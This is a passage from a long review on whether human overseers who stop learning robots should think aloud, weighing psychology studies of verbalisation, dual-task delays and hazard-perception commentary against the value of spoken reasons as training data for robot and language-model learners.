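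Russo and colleagues qualify this last mechanism by suggesting that people with an audience may behave more like people at work than silent laboratory volunteers with nothing at stake do. Overseers are already accountable for accidents, so being recorded may increase their care less than it did for students choosing between imaginary gambles.

Of the four mechanisms, only the benefit of hearing oneself requires a person to speak during the task. The other three can also affect someone who expects to report later. Something like this happened in the 1989 study, where students who solved problems silently, knowing they would describe their thoughts afterwards, also performed differently from the silent control group, mostly in the same direction as students who thought aloud. An overseer who expects questions after every takeover therefore works differently than she would if she expected none.

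### Choosing a word and choosing an action

If speaking uses up capacity that acting needs, the two may compete when people choose what to do. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed research on people doing two simple tasks at once and argued for "a stubborn bottleneck" at this point, one that probably also delays retrieval from memory.

In the standard account, a person responds in three stages, first perceiving something, then choosing a response and then carrying it out. The first and last stages can overlap with another task, but the mind can choose only one response at a time. When two events come close together, the response to the second is therefore delayed. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

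The length of the wait follows from the stages. Suppose that a person needs time *P₁* to perceive the first event and *C₁* to choose a response to it, that the second event comes after a gap *g*, and that she needs *P₂* to perceive it. She can't begin choosing her second response until she has finished choosing the first, so

wait = *P₁* + *C₁* − *g* − *P₂*, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a pothole comes into view and the overseer begins to name it. The figures here are invented but plausible. She needs 150 milliseconds to see the pothole and another 300 to choose the word. If the bell rings 100 milliseconds after the pothole appears and she takes 100 to recognise it, her decision to press stop waits 250 milliseconds, until she has chosen the word. If the bell rings 400 milliseconds after the pothole appears, she has chosen the word by the time she recognises the bell, so her decision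 doesn't wait, although she may still be saying "pothole". On this account, the delay comes from choosing the word, and the mouth movements add little to it.

This theory predicts that an overseer who talks continuously will sometimes respond late to a bell, because she has to keep choosing words. Suppose each choice takes 200 milliseconds and she produces a word every 400. The choosing stage is then busy half the time. If a bell rings while it is busy, her response is delayed by 100 milliseconds on average and by 200 at most. Averaged over all bells, the delay is 50 milliseconds, so a study that reported only the mean would show a quarter of the worst-case delay.

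All of this assumes that choosing a word and choosing an action use the same processing stage. Ferreira and Pashler (2002), in *Central Bottleneck Influences on the Processing Stages of Word Production*, tested this with 108 people who named pictures while telling tones apart. They varied how long people needed to settle on a name, for example by showing the picture after a sentence that made the name easy or hard to guess. On their account, choosing a word is one of the steps that must pass through the bottleneck.

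### Talking at the wheel

Braking for the car in front is closer to an overseer's job than naming pictures is, and Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, found that it is subject to the bottleneck even though it is well practised. In a driving simulator, people counted how many times a light or sound occurred and gave the answer by voice or by hand, and braked when the lead car's brake lights came on. The closer together the two tasks came, the later people braked.

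*The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect* (Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten, 2012) measured the same delay in 48 people using a desktop driving simulator. As the lead car braked, or shortly before, participants saw one of two colours, heard one of two tones or felt one of two vibrations in the steering wheel. Depending on their group, they responded by pressing a paddle or by saying "one" or "two". They braked 174 milliseconds later when the signal coincided with the lead car's braking than when it came 350 milliseconds before, and wider gaps made little further difference. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 5.45 metres in 174 milliseconds.

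People who answered aloud braked sooner than people who used the paddles, after 909 milliseconds on average compared with 1,004. The smallest delays, just under 100 milliseconds, were in the groups that heard a tone or felt a vibration and answered by voice, and the statistical comparisons did not clearly show an effect in those groups. These results fit the idea that tasks interfere less when they use different senses and different kinds of response. They also suggest that an overseer who recorded her reasons by pressing buttons would react more slowly than one who spoke them, at least when the stop control is a pedal or button.

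The figure of 174 milliseconds could be too high for an overseer because Hibberd and colleagues told participants to respond to the tasks in the order they appeared, so people had to deal with the tone before they braked. A sensible employer would tell an overseer to stop talking whenever she needs to stop the robot. The figure could also be too low, because participants chose between only two words and expected the lead car to brake. Overseers choose from their whole vocabulary, and most of the time nothing happens.

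The best evidence on continuous speech among these experiments comes from *Fast cars, slow words* (Hansen, Fuhrmeister and colleagues, 2026). The study recorded 20 German drivers talking freely for seven minutes at a time on prompts such as describing a typical Sunday. They did this while not driving, on an easy simulated road with no traffic, and on a hard one where they had to keep to the left against oncoming cars. The order of the no-driving session varied between people. Their speech on the easy road was about as fluent as when they were not driving. On the hard road they paused more and spoke in shorter stretches, though the differences were small. They spoke for 78 per cent of the time on the hard road, against 81 per cent on the easy one.

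Hansen and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second windows and found that talking and driving tended to get worse together. If the two simply took turns at a bottleneck, one should have gone well while the other suffered. On the hard road, unsteady driving in one window predicted halting speech in the next, and vice versa. They conclude that both tasks draw on a limited supply of attention, and that people cut back on both when it runs out. The evidence is fairly thin, because in one of their two analyses only one of the two measures of driving was reliably linked to speech, and the link was no stronger on the hard road. The drivers also never drove without talking, so the study can't show how much talking worsened their driving.

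The two accounts predict different problems for an overseer. If attention has a bottleneck, she reacts late when the bell rings between words, whether the street is quiet or busy. If attention is a shared supply, talking does little harm on a quiet street, but on a busy one both her reactions and her commentary get worse. A think-aloud test on an empty pavement could therefore find no harm even if talking would impair her at a busy school crossing.

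### When added time is the main cost

Russo and colleagues rank the problems that thinking aloud can cause. Changing how people do the task is unacceptable, leaving thoughts out is less serious, and taking longer is "seldom consequential". They recommend telling people to give up speed first if they can't avoid every problem. This is good advice for experiments, where the researcher can always wait.

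An overseer can't give up speed first. Her loss of speed is hard to estimate, because the 1989 slowdowns do not translate easily to a response that takes about a second. The students took between 1.1 and 7.4 seconds longer, and a delay of that size would make an overseer useless. In proportion, they took 7 to 44 per cent longer, which on a one-second response would be 70 to 440 milliseconds. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers between 35 centimetres and 2.2 metres in that time. Although neither set of figures measures an overseer's delay, the proportional ones seem a better guide, because the students probably spent most of their extra seconds putting a long chain of thoughts into words, and an overseer who hears a bell has no such chain.

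For supervision, the ranking has to change. A missing remark leaves one explanation out of the log, but a late stop may cause a collision, so it is better for the overseer to fall silent than to be slow. Russo and colleagues partly support this. They advise experimenters to limit reminders to keep talking, because reminders make the record fuller but may disturb the task.

These driving experiments also differ from thinking aloud in what people talked about. Participants counted tones or described their Sundays, while an overseer would talk about the scene in front of her. This difference matters because describing the pavement might stop her attention from wandering off the robot, or it might hold her attention on the pavement.

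## The case for training agents on spoken reasons

Psychologists ask whether spoken thoughts match the thinking behind them. Engineers can ask the easier question of whether a robot learns more from a log with the overseer's words than from the same log without them. The words could help even if they were incomplete or if talking had slightly altered them. Engineers can test this by training two robots and comparing them, whereas nobody can directly check what the overseer was thinking when she pressed stop.

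### What unexplained stops teach a robot

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 1,000 moments that look much the same in the camera footage, with a clear pavement and the robot driving normally. (The figures here are invented.) The overseer stopped the robot at 100 of these moments. In 80 cases she had noticed something the camera didn't capture, such as a bicycle bell, and in the other 20 she thought the robot was a little close to the kerb.

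A learner that has only the images and the stops will infer that it should stop 10 per cent of the time when the pavement is clear. If the overseer named the hidden cue on all 80 occasions, the engineer could set those moments aside, leaving 20 stops in 920 moments, or about 2 per cent. If she named it half the time, 60 stops would remain in 960 moments, or about 6 per cent.

| Hidden cues she names | Stops left in the log | Moments left in the log | Stopping rate the learner infers |
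|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 20 of 80 | 80 | 980 | about 8% |
| 40 of 80 | 60 | 960 | about 6% |
| 60 of 80 | 40 | 940 | about 4% |
| 80 of 80 | 20 | 920 | about 2% |

An incomplete record of the overseer's reasons still helps, because naming half of the hidden cues removes nearly half of the error. This holds only if her reasons are true. If she stopped the agent because of a kerb but said it was because of a bell, the agent would miss the lesson about the kerb.

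How much the correction matters depends on the learning algorithm. A robot that always takes the most common action will keep driving whether the rate is 10 per cent or 2 per cent. A robot that chooses actions in proportion to how often the overseer took them will stop about five times at the 10 per cent rate, and about once at the 2 per cent rate, on a route with 50 such stretches of pavement. Without the correction, an algorithm that treats the moments before a takeover as situations to avoid would rate clear pavement as nearly five times as troublesome as it is.

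The robot learns nothing about cyclists if the 80 moments are set aside. The overseer was right to stop it each time, and a robot trained on the cleaned log would have driven on. Sorting the stops by reason makes the robot less likely to stop unnecessarily, but it still needs someone who can hear a cyclist's bell.

### Other uses for a reason

The engineer can also train the robot to predict the overseer's words along with her actions. A stop alone doesn't show the network which part of the image mattered. If the network must also predict "kerb", it has to pick out the kerb, and that should help it choose the right action next time. The robot needs no commentary once it is working, because the network learned to produce the words instead of taking them as input.

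This works only for reasons that the robot's sensors can detect. Nothing in the image of a clear pavement predicts "bell". A network trained on all 100 stops would learn to produce "bell" at random, about 8 per cent of the time, on clear pavement. An engineer would therefore have to sort the stops by whether the sensors could detect the reason before using the words as a target.

The overseer's remarks can also show the engineer which sensor the robot lacks. If she mentions a sound at most of the unexplained stops on clear pavement, the robot needs a microphone. This use of her speech is the least demanding, because she can leave out half of the bicycle bells and say "bike" two seconds late without changing which kind of cue she mentions most. It fails only if she rarely mentions some kinds of cue at all. If she supervises from beside the robot, the recording of her voice may also contain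 the bell, and her remark then shows which of the recorded sounds mattered.

### A model of when people step in

Most methods that learn from takeovers use only the periods when the person is in control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that the other periods are informative too, because an overseer who leaves the robot alone has judged it good enough. To use this information, they model how a person decides whether to step in.

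Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is likely to step in because she expects the robot to hit the jar, and less likely to if the jar is plastic. The decision depends on what she expects the robot to do, since she has to act before she sees it, and on how bad the result would be. With a single preferred action, the model reduces to

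*p*(takeover) = Φ(*H* − *R* − *c*)

Here *H* is the value of the action she would take herself, *R* is the average value of what she expects the robot to do, and *c* is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and gives 50 per cent at zero. The full model averages this probability over all the actions she might take, where better actions are more likely. MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the overseer's expectations of the robot.

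The invented log shows how a hidden cue misleads such a model. Suppose *c* is 2. On clear pavement the overseer would drive on and expects the robot to do the same, so *H* equals *R* and the chance of a takeover is Φ(−2), or about 2 per cent. In the log, the rate is 10 per cent, which is Φ(−1.28). To fit that rate, the model has to infer a gap of 0.72 between *H* and *R* that does not exist. It can do this by overestimating the value of stopping on clear pavement, or by wrongly inferring that the overseer expects the robot to do something foolish there.

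MILE has no input for stated reasons, but its structure suggests where they could go. When the overseer says "bike", the engineer could leave that moment out of the calculation, or add the bike to the description of the situation during training so that the model attributes the value of stopping to the bike and not to the pavement. If the overseer says "I thought it was going to turn", the stop is evidence about her expectations, so it should update the network that represents them and not the policy.

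In Korkmaz and Bıyık's four simulated tasks, MILE beat or tied with every rival method, but the simulated overseers decided when to step in according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. The evidence from people is more convincing. A real robot arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of three supervised attempts, while similar methods barely improved. Ten people then supervised the same task, taking over between 30 and 40 per cent of the time, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did. Little in that task could be hidden from the robot, so the study does not show how well MILE works when an overseer reacts to something the robot cannot detect, such as a bell.

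The model also considers only the current situation, and it assumes that overseers can accurately predict what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people sometimes wait to see whether a robot will recover, so a late takeover can mislead the model as well. A remark such as "let's see if it sorts itself out" would help by showing that the overseer was waiting.

### Explaining a frog's moves

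Engineers first collected spoken reasons to make machines explain their actions. In an early attempt, *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had 12 people think aloud while playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. The players uploaded their videos to a transcription service and matched their remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs.

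The researchers then used the pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generated similar sentences for every situation in the game. They trained a neural network on these sentences, which *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, describes as semi-synthetic data. Given a situation and a move, the network produced the right kind of explanation between 69 and 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always giving the most common explanation would have been right at most about 20 per cent of the time.

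Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected the training data for *Automated Rationale Generation* directly from 60 players, who supplied more than 2,000 explanations. After each move the game paused for 10 seconds, the microphone came on and the player explained the move. Speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript immediately or while watching a replay at the end. Because players often repeated a move for the same reason, a button let them reuse their last explanation.

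Pausing the game solved the problem of matching players' words to their actions, but activities such as cycling can't be paused. The pause also meant that, although the researchers called their method think-aloud, they collected prompted explanations of moves players had already made rather than thoughts spoken during play.

In a study of 128 people, participants rated the network's explanations above randomly chosen human ones and below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared two versions of the network, one that used the whole board and one that used only the area around the frog, which is all a learning agent needs to play well. Forty-eight said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other. But an explanation based on the whole board can mention a truck that an agent with the narrower view never took into account.

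That result is a warning about judging reasons by how convincing they sound. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationales need not reveal how the agent really decides, and the 2017 paper added that people, too, may invent plausible reasons when pressed. They wanted explanations that people could follow, and an invented reason may be enough for that. But an agent that learned how to act from the same reasons would also learn from the invented ones.

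### Drivers who commentate

In September 2023 the British self-driving company Wayve announced LINGO-1 in a press release, *Robot car talk*. The model was trained on recordings of the company's expert drivers commentating as they drove on real roads. It could describe a scene and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve called it an open-loop commentator, meaning its words did not control the car. The Decoder reported Wayve's estimate that LINGO-1 was 60 per cent as accurate as human drivers. Its training data came only from the UK.

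A commentary model trained on drivers' speech learns what a person would probably say about a scene. If the car slows down near a crossing, LINGO-1 might mention a pedestrian because drivers usually do, even if the pedestrian didn't affect the car's driving. The *Frogger* explanations have the same weakness, but it matters more on the road.

Wayve later combined commentary and driving in LINGO-2, where a single language model predicts the car's path and produces the commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. This applies the idea of predicting the overseer's words along with her actions to driving a car. Wayve expected language to speed up learning, but its 2023 release did not compare a car trained with commentary to one trained without it.

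Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, also worked on *LingoQA*, a public test of such models by Marcu, Chen and colleagues. It contains 28,000 short driving videos with 419,000 annotations. GPT-4V, then a leading model, answered 59.6 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 96.6 per cent for people. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed. The test measures answers about a scene, so a model could do well on it and still give the wrong reason for its own braking.

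### Whether words add anything to actions

The engineer's argument assumes that speech contains information that actions do not. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on decisions about risk, using recordings of 72 people who talked through 19 choices between gambles before making each one. A language model then wrote small programs to predict each person's choices. In one condition it worked from the choices alone, and in the other it also had the transcripts. The researchers scored every program on 10 choices that the language model had not been given.

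With the transcripts, the best program fitted the held-out choices better for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically reliable. The best program also belonged to a different family for 50 people (69.4 per cent). The most common change was from programs that work out what each gamble is worth and compare the two directly to programs that first adjust and combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble. A person's choices can fit either account, and the transcript helped to decide between them. Similarly, either a bell or an overseer's nervousness could explain a stop on clear pavement.

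The improvement in prediction is better established than the change of family. Xie and colleagues don't report how many people would have changed family if the search had run twice on the choices alone, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the 50. Everyone in the study thought aloud, so the programs may not describe silent choices as well.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether reasons improve training, although it covers chat, not robots. In the study, 1,058 people used AI assistants for everyday tasks and typed private notes on why they had sent a message and what they thought of each reply. The assistants never received the notes. Three leading language models predicted the user's next message better when given the notes as well as the conversation, scoring 30.6 out of 100 for similarity instead of 21.6.

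They then trained a small language model to prefer improved replies over the ones that users had disliked. One version based the improvements on users' next messages, and the other based them on users' private notes. On a standard test of following instructions, the model trained on messages won 44.0 per cent of its comparisons and the model trained on notes won 47.9 per cent. The gain may come largely from having about twice as many examples, because the notes revealed about 1,000 unsatisfactory replies and the messages in the same conversations revealed 450. The notes are still useful to an engineer because they record complaints that users left out of their messages.

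An overseer thinking aloud might likewise mention faults that never led to a takeover, for example by saying "bit close to that bin". But Jin and colleagues' users could stop and type whenever they liked, because the chat didn't continue until they replied. Even so, the researchers warn that expecting to write a note may have sharpened or polarised users' opinions.

### Letting a language model write the reasons

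Recording people is slow and expensive, but a language model could supply the reasons instead. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) combined human and generated thoughts. They built a simulated user, a language model that plays a person so that an AI agent can practise conversation. They trained it first on 21.2 million examples of what people write to assistants, then on the 2,155 conversations that Jin and colleagues had collected. They used the notes that real users had typed to teach it to write a private thought before each message.

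The thoughts that then trained the agent came from the simulated user, which generated a private thought and a public answer each time the agent replied. Another model turned both into a short coaching note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent with access to the note then scored the agent's original reply, and training put more weight on the words that the note made more likely. The finished agent works without notes. Phan and colleagues state that the thoughts are model-generated and are not observations of anyone's state of mind.

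Coaching raised the agent's average score from 29.54 to 31.09. The score rose with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which was used in training. The coach used the simulated user's answer as well as its thought, so the result does not show how much the thought contributed. Real people might also respond to the agent differently than simulated users do.

A February 2026 study gives a reason to doubt thoughts that a language model writes without such training. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) took 630 remarks that 10 students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software, and asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. Its versions were much longer than the students' and followed much more smoothly from what came before. For example, where one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote out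 a solution route for the whole problem.

Giving GPT-4.1 more information about the problem made its remarks slightly more similar to the students' but also more unnaturally coherent. It overestimated how well the students would do, predicting that they would get 69 per cent of the steps right, or 83 per cent when it had the extra information. They got about 36 per cent right. A smaller open model also produced overly coherent remarks and overestimated the students.

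Borchers and colleagues used one set of novices, simple prompts and a model that newer ones have since surpassed. They suggest that training on real think-aloud recordings could help, and Phan and colleagues' simulated user is a step in that direction. The style of generated thoughts may well improve, so that a model no longer expands an overseer's "er, bike" into a paragraph on pedestrian safety.

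A hidden cue is a harder problem, because better style does not supply missing information. Jin and colleagues asked three leading models to infer why users had sent their messages. The models could read the conversation, yet they averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale of similarity to the users' own notes, which is less than partial overlap. The delivery robot's log shows clear pavement whether or not a bell rang, so a model reading it might attribute all 80 of those stops to the kerb, which is in the picture. The learner would then be back at a stopping rate of 10 per cent, with 80 false reasons in its training data. Language models can be more useful after the overseer has spoken, by sorting her remarks, much as one coded the puzzle recordings of Wurgaft and colleagues.

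## Does speaking slow or change the decision to intervene?

A language model cannot identify a bell that only the overseer heard, so she has to mention it herself while the robot keeps moving. Speaking could affect her interventions in three ways. It might delay them, so that she still stops the robot for a cyclist, but later. It might distract her, so that she misses the cyclist while describing a bin. Or it might change her judgment of what deserves a stop, so that she halts the robot for a cyclist on the far side of the road whom she would normally ignore.

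A late stop puts more of the robot's mistake in the log before the correction begins. A missed stop leaves the mistake uncorrected, and a changed threshold for stopping alters which situations lead to a stop.

In the experiments that test the effects of speaking, students fought simulated fires, controlled simulated systems and watched films of traffic, but none supervised a learning agent. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people supervising agents take over, and Zhu and colleagues examined how late takeovers affect learning, but neither study set out to compare talking with silence. The evidence on overseers who talk therefore comes by analogy from the student experiments, and the analogy is closest for tasks in which events continue while the person thinks.

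### Fires that spread and systems that wait

*Fire Chief* is a computer simulation in which players fight a forest fire that keeps developing while they decide what to do. Researchers trained 60 students to play it and randomly assigned them to play in silence, voice the bases of their decisions, or voice other thoughts. Players who voiced the bases of their decisions did significantly worse on average than silent players. Players who voiced other thoughts scored between the two groups, but the difference between them and silent players was small enough to be due to chance.

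This is good evidence that an explanation prompt can harm people who are working against the clock. It is weaker evidence that plain thinking aloud is harmless. With 20 people in each group, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, so it could easily miss a moderate harm. The results also don't establish that explaining was worse than plain thinking aloud, because two conditions can have similar true effects even when only one result is statistically significant.

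McGeorge and Burton (1989), in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, found the opposite effect. In two experiments, people controlled a simulated system that earlier participants had tended to master without being able to say how. In a well-known task of this kind, people run a sugar factory by repeatedly setting the size of the workforce and seeing how much sugar the factory makes. The people McGeorge and Burton asked to verbalise their reasoning controlled the system significantly better.

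Pace is the obvious explanation for the difference. Participants dealt with McGeorge and Burton's system in a series of exchanges, which suggests that it waited for each decision. People can then look for a reason without falling behind, and doing so may help them work out how the system behaves. In *Fire Chief*, the fire keeps spreading while they look. Pace would also explain why stating a reason for each move helped people with the Tower of Hanoi, where nothing changes between moves.

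But the experiments also differed in training. The *Fire Chief* players had finished theirs, while McGeorge and Burton's participants were still learning how their system worked, so they had more to gain from reflecting on it. McGeorge and Burton also found that graphs of the system's behaviour helped people. They suggest that talking and graphs both make it easier to take in information, so either can hide the other's benefit. If so, an overseer with a clear display of the robot's state would gain less from explaining herself than one without.

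Researchers could settle this by running one simulation at two speeds with equally trained players. Until someone does, pace seems the better explanation, because it also fits the improvements from explaining on puzzles. Overseers work at both speeds. On an empty pavement, an overseer has time to work out why the robot keeps moving close to the wall, and saying the reason aloud may improve her supervision. When a child runs out, searching for a reason takes time she needs to stop the robot.

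### Commentary on a filmed road

The *Fire Chief* result is an overall performance score, so it doesn't show whether the explainers acted too late, overlooked new outbreaks or chose different fires to fight. Hazard perception tests give more detail. People watch films shot from the driver's seat and press a key when they see something that would force a driver to brake or swerve. This resembles supervision because the scene keeps changing and people respond by pressing a single button.

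Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, had people give a running commentary on the road while taking a hazard perception test. In the first experiment, people giving commentary responded to hazards significantly more slowly than silent people with no commentary training. The second experiment also tested a shorter style of commentary, meant to reduce the load. Both styles made people slower and less accurate than silence, and the shorter style was no better than the full one.

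The silent people in the first experiment had neither learned how to commentate nor spoken, so either difference could have caused the delay. *Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017) tested the two separately. It analysed 46 people, who all first watched a 30-minute driving film and pressed a key for every hazard. About half heard an expert driver's commentary on the film, and the others watched it without sound. Everyone then took three tests of about seven minutes, each with ten hazards. Half of the people in each group commentated during the first two tests, and everyone was silent in the third. The table gives the results for the first two tests.

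| Opening film | During the tests | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no sound | silent | baseline | baseline |
| no sound | commentating | no loss found | no loss found |
| expert commentary | silent | better, in the first test only | unchanged |
| expert commentary | commentating | worse in both tests | about 400 ms slower |

Scaling Russo and colleagues' slowdowns to a one-second response gives a delay of 70 to 440 milliseconds, so 400 milliseconds is near the top of that range.

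The impairment from speaking did not shrink in the second test. But the people had practised for only about seven minutes, so the result does not show whether an overseer would adapt over months of shifts. Young and colleagues note that British police guidance on pursuits already advises drivers to leave the radio commentary to a passenger when there is one, which spares the driver this load.

More surprisingly, commentating did not impair the performance of people who had not heard the expert. Young and colleagues suspect that the expert's example led those who heard it to make more predictions about what other road users would do. This is plausible, but the researchers did not analyse the recordings, and they had told the other commentators to make predictions too. Both groups also made shorter glances while speaking, which suggests that they talked a similar amount.

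In an earlier study described by Young and colleagues, Crundall and Underwood (1997) asked people to say what they were looking at and thinking during a hazard test, using instructions modelled on Ericsson and Simon's. This did not change their responses or eye movements. Along with the small shortfall in *Fire Chief*, this suggests that voicing thoughts interferes with an overseer's work much less than following a prescribed commentary or giving reasons. The evidence does not rule out some interference, because there were only 12 untrained commentators, and the follow-up tests on speed and accuracy compared them with the trained commentators instead of with the people who stayed silent.

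### Late presses and missing presses

The 400-millisecond delay probably partly reflects hazards that people missed. When someone didn't respond to a hazard, Young and colleagues recorded the longest response time that would still have counted as correct. This prevents people from seeming fast because they responded only to the obvious hazards, but extra misses then raise the average even if nobody responds more slowly. If the cut-off came 4 seconds after a typical response, five extra misses per hundred hazards would add 200 milliseconds to the average, half the reported delay. The slower group was also less accurate, so at least part of its delay may have come from misses.

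The accuracy score also combines two kinds of error. Young and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the person missed the hazard or pressed the key far more often than others did during the same film, typically 5 to 20 times for one hazard. They removed two people from these analyses who had pressed that often for most of the hazards, both from the group that commentated after hearing the expert. Two people are too few to prove anything, but this is a hint that commentary can make some people press too readily while it makes others press late.

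An overseer who stops a robot at every shadow and one who overlooks a cyclist would both score poorly on accuracy, but an agent would learn very different things from their logs. The engineer needs separate figures for how long correct stops took, how many hazards passed without a stop and how many stops were unnecessary.

### Where the delay arises

In the 2014 experiments, Young and colleagues also tracked people's eyes. Commentators first looked at each hazard at about the same time as people who stayed silent, but they pressed the key later. The delay therefore seems to arise after the first look, while the viewer recognises the object, judges that it is dangerous and decides to press.

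The bottleneck theory predicts a delay at the last of these steps, because a person has to finish choosing a word before she can choose to press. Judging danger also takes time. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* reviews evidence that novice drivers often see a hazard as early as experienced drivers but take longer to respond, and that people respond faster to hazards they rate as riskier. Commentary might therefore slow an overseer by leaving her less capacity to judge how dangerous the pedestrian is. Commentators' glances were shorter, so she might also look without taking much in.

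The 2017 experiment complicates the eye-tracking evidence. During the second test, people who were commentating took longer to look at hazards than people who were silent. Among those who had not heard the expert, commentators first looked an average of 2.3 seconds after the hazard began, while silent participants looked almost as soon as it began. Yet these commentators did not press any later. The averages were very uncertain, with standard errors of about a second, and people can notice a moving car without looking straight at it. The time of the first look is therefore a rough guide to when somebody noticed a hazard, and the 2014 result is only suggestive.

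Talking may also interfere more at some points in a remark than at others. Rann and Almor (2022), in *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, had 74 students use a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target while they answered spoken or written prompts. Their tracking got worse as they prepared and began to speak, then improved steadily while they spoke. If the same is true of overseers, a bell that rings as an overseer starts a sentence will delay her more than one that rings near the end. This could explain why the clipped commentary was no better, since she may start just as many remarks even if each one is shorter.

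Rann and Almor measured steering, not hazard detection. People who answer a prompt must also attend to someone else's question. An overseer can choose when to begin a remark, so she could wait for a quiet moment unless her instructions require her to talk continuously.

What an employer can do about the delay depends on whether talking slows the overseer's reaction or her recognition of the danger. If she knows the cyclist is in danger but is still choosing a word, she might learn to abandon the sentence and press stop. If talking has made her slower to realise that the cyclist is in danger, she can't choose to hurry, because she doesn't yet know that she needs to.

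Thinking aloud will impair some overseers more than others. *Working Memory Capacity and Hazard Perception in Driving* describes research in which most people drove worse with a second task, while a small percentage, all with a high capacity for holding and using information, braked just as well. Experience may offer little protection. According to Isler, Starkey and Williamson's *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, McKenna and Farrand (1999) found that saying random letters interfered heavily with hazard perception in experienced drivers, who could end up much worse than novices. Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests that talking should slow a veteran less, because her skill has become automatic, but watching for hazards may never become automatic in the way that steering does. Talk about the scene might interfere less than random letters, which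 have nothing to do with the road.

### A different idea of what deserves a stop

Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell danger from safety and how much evidence she needs before calling something dangerous. Suppose an overseer's sense of danger, on some scale, averages 0 in harmless moments and 2 during real hazards, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she stops the robot whenever it exceeds 1, she catches 84 per cent of hazards and also stops in 16 per cent of harmless moments. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises these rates to 93 and 31 per cent.

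Over 100 moments that include 10 real hazards, the lower threshold raises the overseer's stops from about 23 to about 37, but she catches less than one extra hazard. She is no better at telling danger from safety, and an agent that copies her will stop much more often.

Studies of commentary training suggest that talking about hazards can cause such a change. Isler and colleagues had eight drivers aged 18 or 19 watch 12 traffic films and point out every actual or potential hazard aloud. Sixteen others watched the films in silence or watched television commercials. In a test afterwards, all of them clicked a mouse for each immediate hazard and named it, while keeping a moving dot inside a square. The two groups had been similar before the training, but the trained drivers now found 77.2 per cent of the hazards, compared with 62.5 per cent for the others. Both groups kept track of the dot equally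 well.

The trained group was also faster, responding after 6.83 seconds against 7.65 for the other group. The 6.83 figure is less certain than the detection rate, because elsewhere in the paper Isler and colleagues give the trained group's time as 7.66 seconds, which looks like the other group's result copied by mistake.

Either better perception or a lower threshold for reporting hazards could produce these results. Isler and colleagues discarded any click that the driver did not follow with a correct description of a hazard, so they have no count of needless clicks. They think training may have made young drivers more willing to report hazards, and they cite Wallis and Horswill (2007), who found that trained drivers responded sooner and more often than novices but were no better at telling how hazardous a scene was.

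Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010), in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*, found benefits for learner drivers taught to commentate. Commentary could still slow drivers while they give it, because people can learn from an exercise that slows them. The benefit may come mainly from paying attention, though. In the 2017 experiment, where the comparison group also searched the opening film for hazards, the expert's commentary improved accuracy only in the first silent test. By the third test there was no difference between any of the groups, including the people who had practised commentating.

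An overseer who thinks aloud for a week may return to silent work with a lower threshold for intervening, and her log would then mix two styles of supervision. The 2017 result suggests that the change could fade quickly, at least in licensed drivers.

A stop can come late because the overseer's threshold for intervening has risen or because she responds slowly. The model that Zhu and colleagues use shows how to tell these apart. In it, the overseer steps in when the robot's accumulated error exceeds her tolerance, which is this kind of threshold. Suppose her tolerance is 2 units of error and she needs 1 second to respond after the error exceeds it. The table gives the time from the start of a mistake to the takeover for a slow drift, which adds half a unit of error per second, and a sharp swerve, which adds 4 units per second.

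| Overseer | Slow drift | Sharp swerve |
|---|---|---|
| silent | 5.0 s | 1.5 s |
| talking, responds 0.4 s more slowly | 5.4 s | 1.9 s |
| talking, tolerance raised from 2 to 3 | 7.0 s | 1.75 s |

A slower response delays intervention equally for both mistakes. A higher tolerance barely delays it for the swerve but adds 2 seconds for the drift. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising a robot arm tended to take over after progress had stalled, which is more like the drift. In such work, a change in the overseer's tolerance would matter more than responding a few hundred milliseconds slower, and a test that used only sudden hazards would miss that change.

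### Five more actions before the stop

Suppose the delivery robot chooses ten actions a second and begins to veer towards the kerb. A silent overseer takes over after 1 second and a talking one after 1.5 seconds. The extra half-second adds five veering actions to the log, and how much harm they do depends on how the learning algorithm treats actions that nobody interrupted.

HG-DAgger learns from the human's corrections, so it does not learn to copy the five actions. But each correction begins closer to the kerb, so the agent gets no examples of how to recover from a slight veer. Zhu and colleagues found that learning from delayed takeovers was less effective overall than learning from prompt ones.

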